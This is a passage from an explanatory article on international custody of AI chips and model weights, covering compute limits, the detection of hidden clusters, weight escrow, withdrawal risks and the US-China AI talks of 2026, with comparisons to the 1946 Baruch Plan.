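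A larger cluster anywhere else would break the treaty whatever its owner was doing with it, which applies the "red light" idea of 1946 to chips. Inside declared sites, though, inspectors would again have to tell lawful from unlawful use of the same equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables to limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training requires far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model.

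Hidden chips are a more difficult problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and say that finding sites with fewer than 100 may start to become quite difficult. They assume that each chip performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in training. The time N chips need to reach the banned limit is then

10^24 / (N × 9.9 × 10^14) seconds

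or two years for 16 chips, about four months for 100 and 12 days for 1,000. A state could therefore break the treaty's main rule within weeks, using a cluster that other governments might never find. Factory records would probably be a better safeguard than searches, because inspectors who know how many chips the factories shipped can see how many are missing.

### Refusal, seizure and withdrawal

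The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions. A French company would need the consent of two foreign governments for a medium-sized training run, though it could keep running existing models. The council would also have to agree unanimously before inspectors could search a suspected site at short notice, so either government could block a search of its own territory. Baruch had tried to abolish a similar veto over punishments.

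Scher and colleagues rely on other checks between China and the United States. Each would use its own intelligence services, and as a last resort the treaty would allow any member to sabotage or bomb a site where it had credible evidence of forbidden work. The two countries would then restrain each other mainly through threats, while the technical body would have more real authority over everyone else.

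A host government could also expel the inspectors and keep the chips. On the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in less than three hours and match the computing used for GPT-4 in a little over two days. No one knows how long a state would need to build something dangerous, but the warning time could be short. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because existing AI is useful. They estimate that scrapping all the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They also want chips that the council can disable remotely, but secure versions could take two to five years to develop.

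A member that left the treaty would still have the chips on its territory, but other members would normally refuse to sell it more. AI chips last only a few years, so this penalty would be slow but serious for a country that cannot make its own. To stop a state from joining, building chip factories and then leaving, every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's approval. The council could also cap the number of chips made each year.

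Seizing MAGIC's laboratory would be worse for the other members, because the host would gain the best models and the chips to run them when everyone else had stopped building their own. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. This would spread the risk, much as the 1946 plan did, but they acknowledge that it would make security and control harder.

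### Why weights are harder to hold

Unlike a state that deposits plutonium, a company that deposits a model's weights can keep a perfect copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Copying it takes 64 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft treaty counts separate machines as one cluster. No inspector can prove that a copy does not exist elsewhere.

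Spreading the weights among several sites does not help in the way that spreading uranium does, because each site holds the whole model rather than part of a stock, so every additional site gives a thief another chance to steal it. Custody also comes too late for models already published. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. The draft treaty limits further training on these models to 10^23 operations but does not try to recall them.

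Depositing weights with a custodian, known as escrow, could still serve three purposes. One is continuity of access. Software companies sometimes leave their source code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the company fails. A custodian could likewise release the weights to a government whose AI supplier had cut it off. The deposit could serve any number of governments at once, whereas the bank in Kazakhstan can supply only three reactor reloads. But the custodian could never take the weights back, and the government could retrain the model to remove its safety limits. The custodian could avoid both problems by running the model for the government on the custodian's own chips, if it had enough of them.

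The second purpose is inspection. The custodian could test the deposited model for dangerous abilities and compute a short digital fingerprint from its weights. Inspectors at a data centre could then check whether the model running there had the same fingerprint. A match would show that the company was using the approved model on those chips, but inspectors would learn nothing about chips they had not found.

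The third is joint consent. The custodian could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that no holder could run the model alone. Suppose the key is 7. The custodian draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives one point on it to each of three holders: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can work out the line and find the key, which is the value of y when x is zero. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the y-axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

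The number of shares required determines who can block access. If the supplier's government, the customer's government and an international custodian each hold one share, and all three are needed, the supplier can block the customer just as it could without escrow. If two are enough, the custodian decides every dispute between the two governments. A two-share rule would give customers a real guarantee, so suppliers would probably resist it.

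Joint consent works only if nobody has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The developer would have to train the model inside a monitored site from the start and encrypt the weights before they left the site. Escrow of the weights also depends on custody of the chips, because the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the site at that moment could steal them.

### Would custody work, and would states accept it?

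Advocates can point to how few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. In this respect, chips are better suited to custody than uranium was in 1946, because a state can look for uranium in its own ground but needs a specialized factory to make chips.

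This advantage may not last. The consultants of 1946 also thought rich uranium deposits were rare, and prospectors soon found more. China already makes some AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that controls built into chips are feasible in principle but unevenly developed, and warns that production will not stay concentrated indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments act before the chips spread, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access instead. This would not require a treaty, but a cloud company and its government could then cut off the buyer.

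Critics of computing limits argue that smaller models will catch up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft treaty sets the same limit suggested for MAGIC in 2023, but by 2025 that limit allowed models that would have needed nine times as much computing two years earlier.

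Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, because a falling limit would eventually cover home computers, and they do not want those monitored. Restricting research means monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but keeping track of scientists was one of the burdens that turned the 1946 consultants against inspection.

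Another objection is that a single site concentrates power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligent AI. This is a fair defence of a treaty under which nobody builds such a system. It is a weaker defence of MAGIC, which would build advanced AI, because its members could not be sure who would control it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralised safety research might also be slower, because competing groups try more approaches.

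The hardest objection to answer is that states will not give up a lead. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan's failure, found that radical proposals can win official support, but that much of it may be cynical or short-lived. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side can also expose the other to attack. The study cites Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, who saw that the plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources and scientific progress before the United States gave up anything. A register of chips could put China in a similar position, although the draft treaty would require the United States to file one by the same date.

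Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear technology was. Private companies lead its development, cheating is harder to verify, and a country keeps gaining from further advances, whereas more bombs add little once it can retaliate against any attack. They also suggest that control might have succeeded in 1946 if the United States and the Soviet Union had been more equal. The United States and China are now much closer in AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks this closeness makes cooperation harder because China can still believe it will catch up.

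Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. The history of nuclear control supports this, since governments rejected international ownership but later accepted inspection of plants they owned. The chip register would require governments to accept something similar, while a single world laboratory would require them to accept much more.

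### What governments have agreed

No government is publicly known to have placed AI chips or weights in international custody, or to have agreed to do so. The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' announcements after a summit in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements. The American one uses the term "super intelligence" for what the Chinese one calls AI. The next exchange is due by November.

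The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. These would likely include an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover shared technology or comprehensive rules. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, given their relations.

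Scher and colleagues would introduce their treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence, and an incident channel could be one of these. Governments would find the next steps much harder to accept, because registering their chips would reveal how much AI they could build, whereas reporting an accident reveals only one event.
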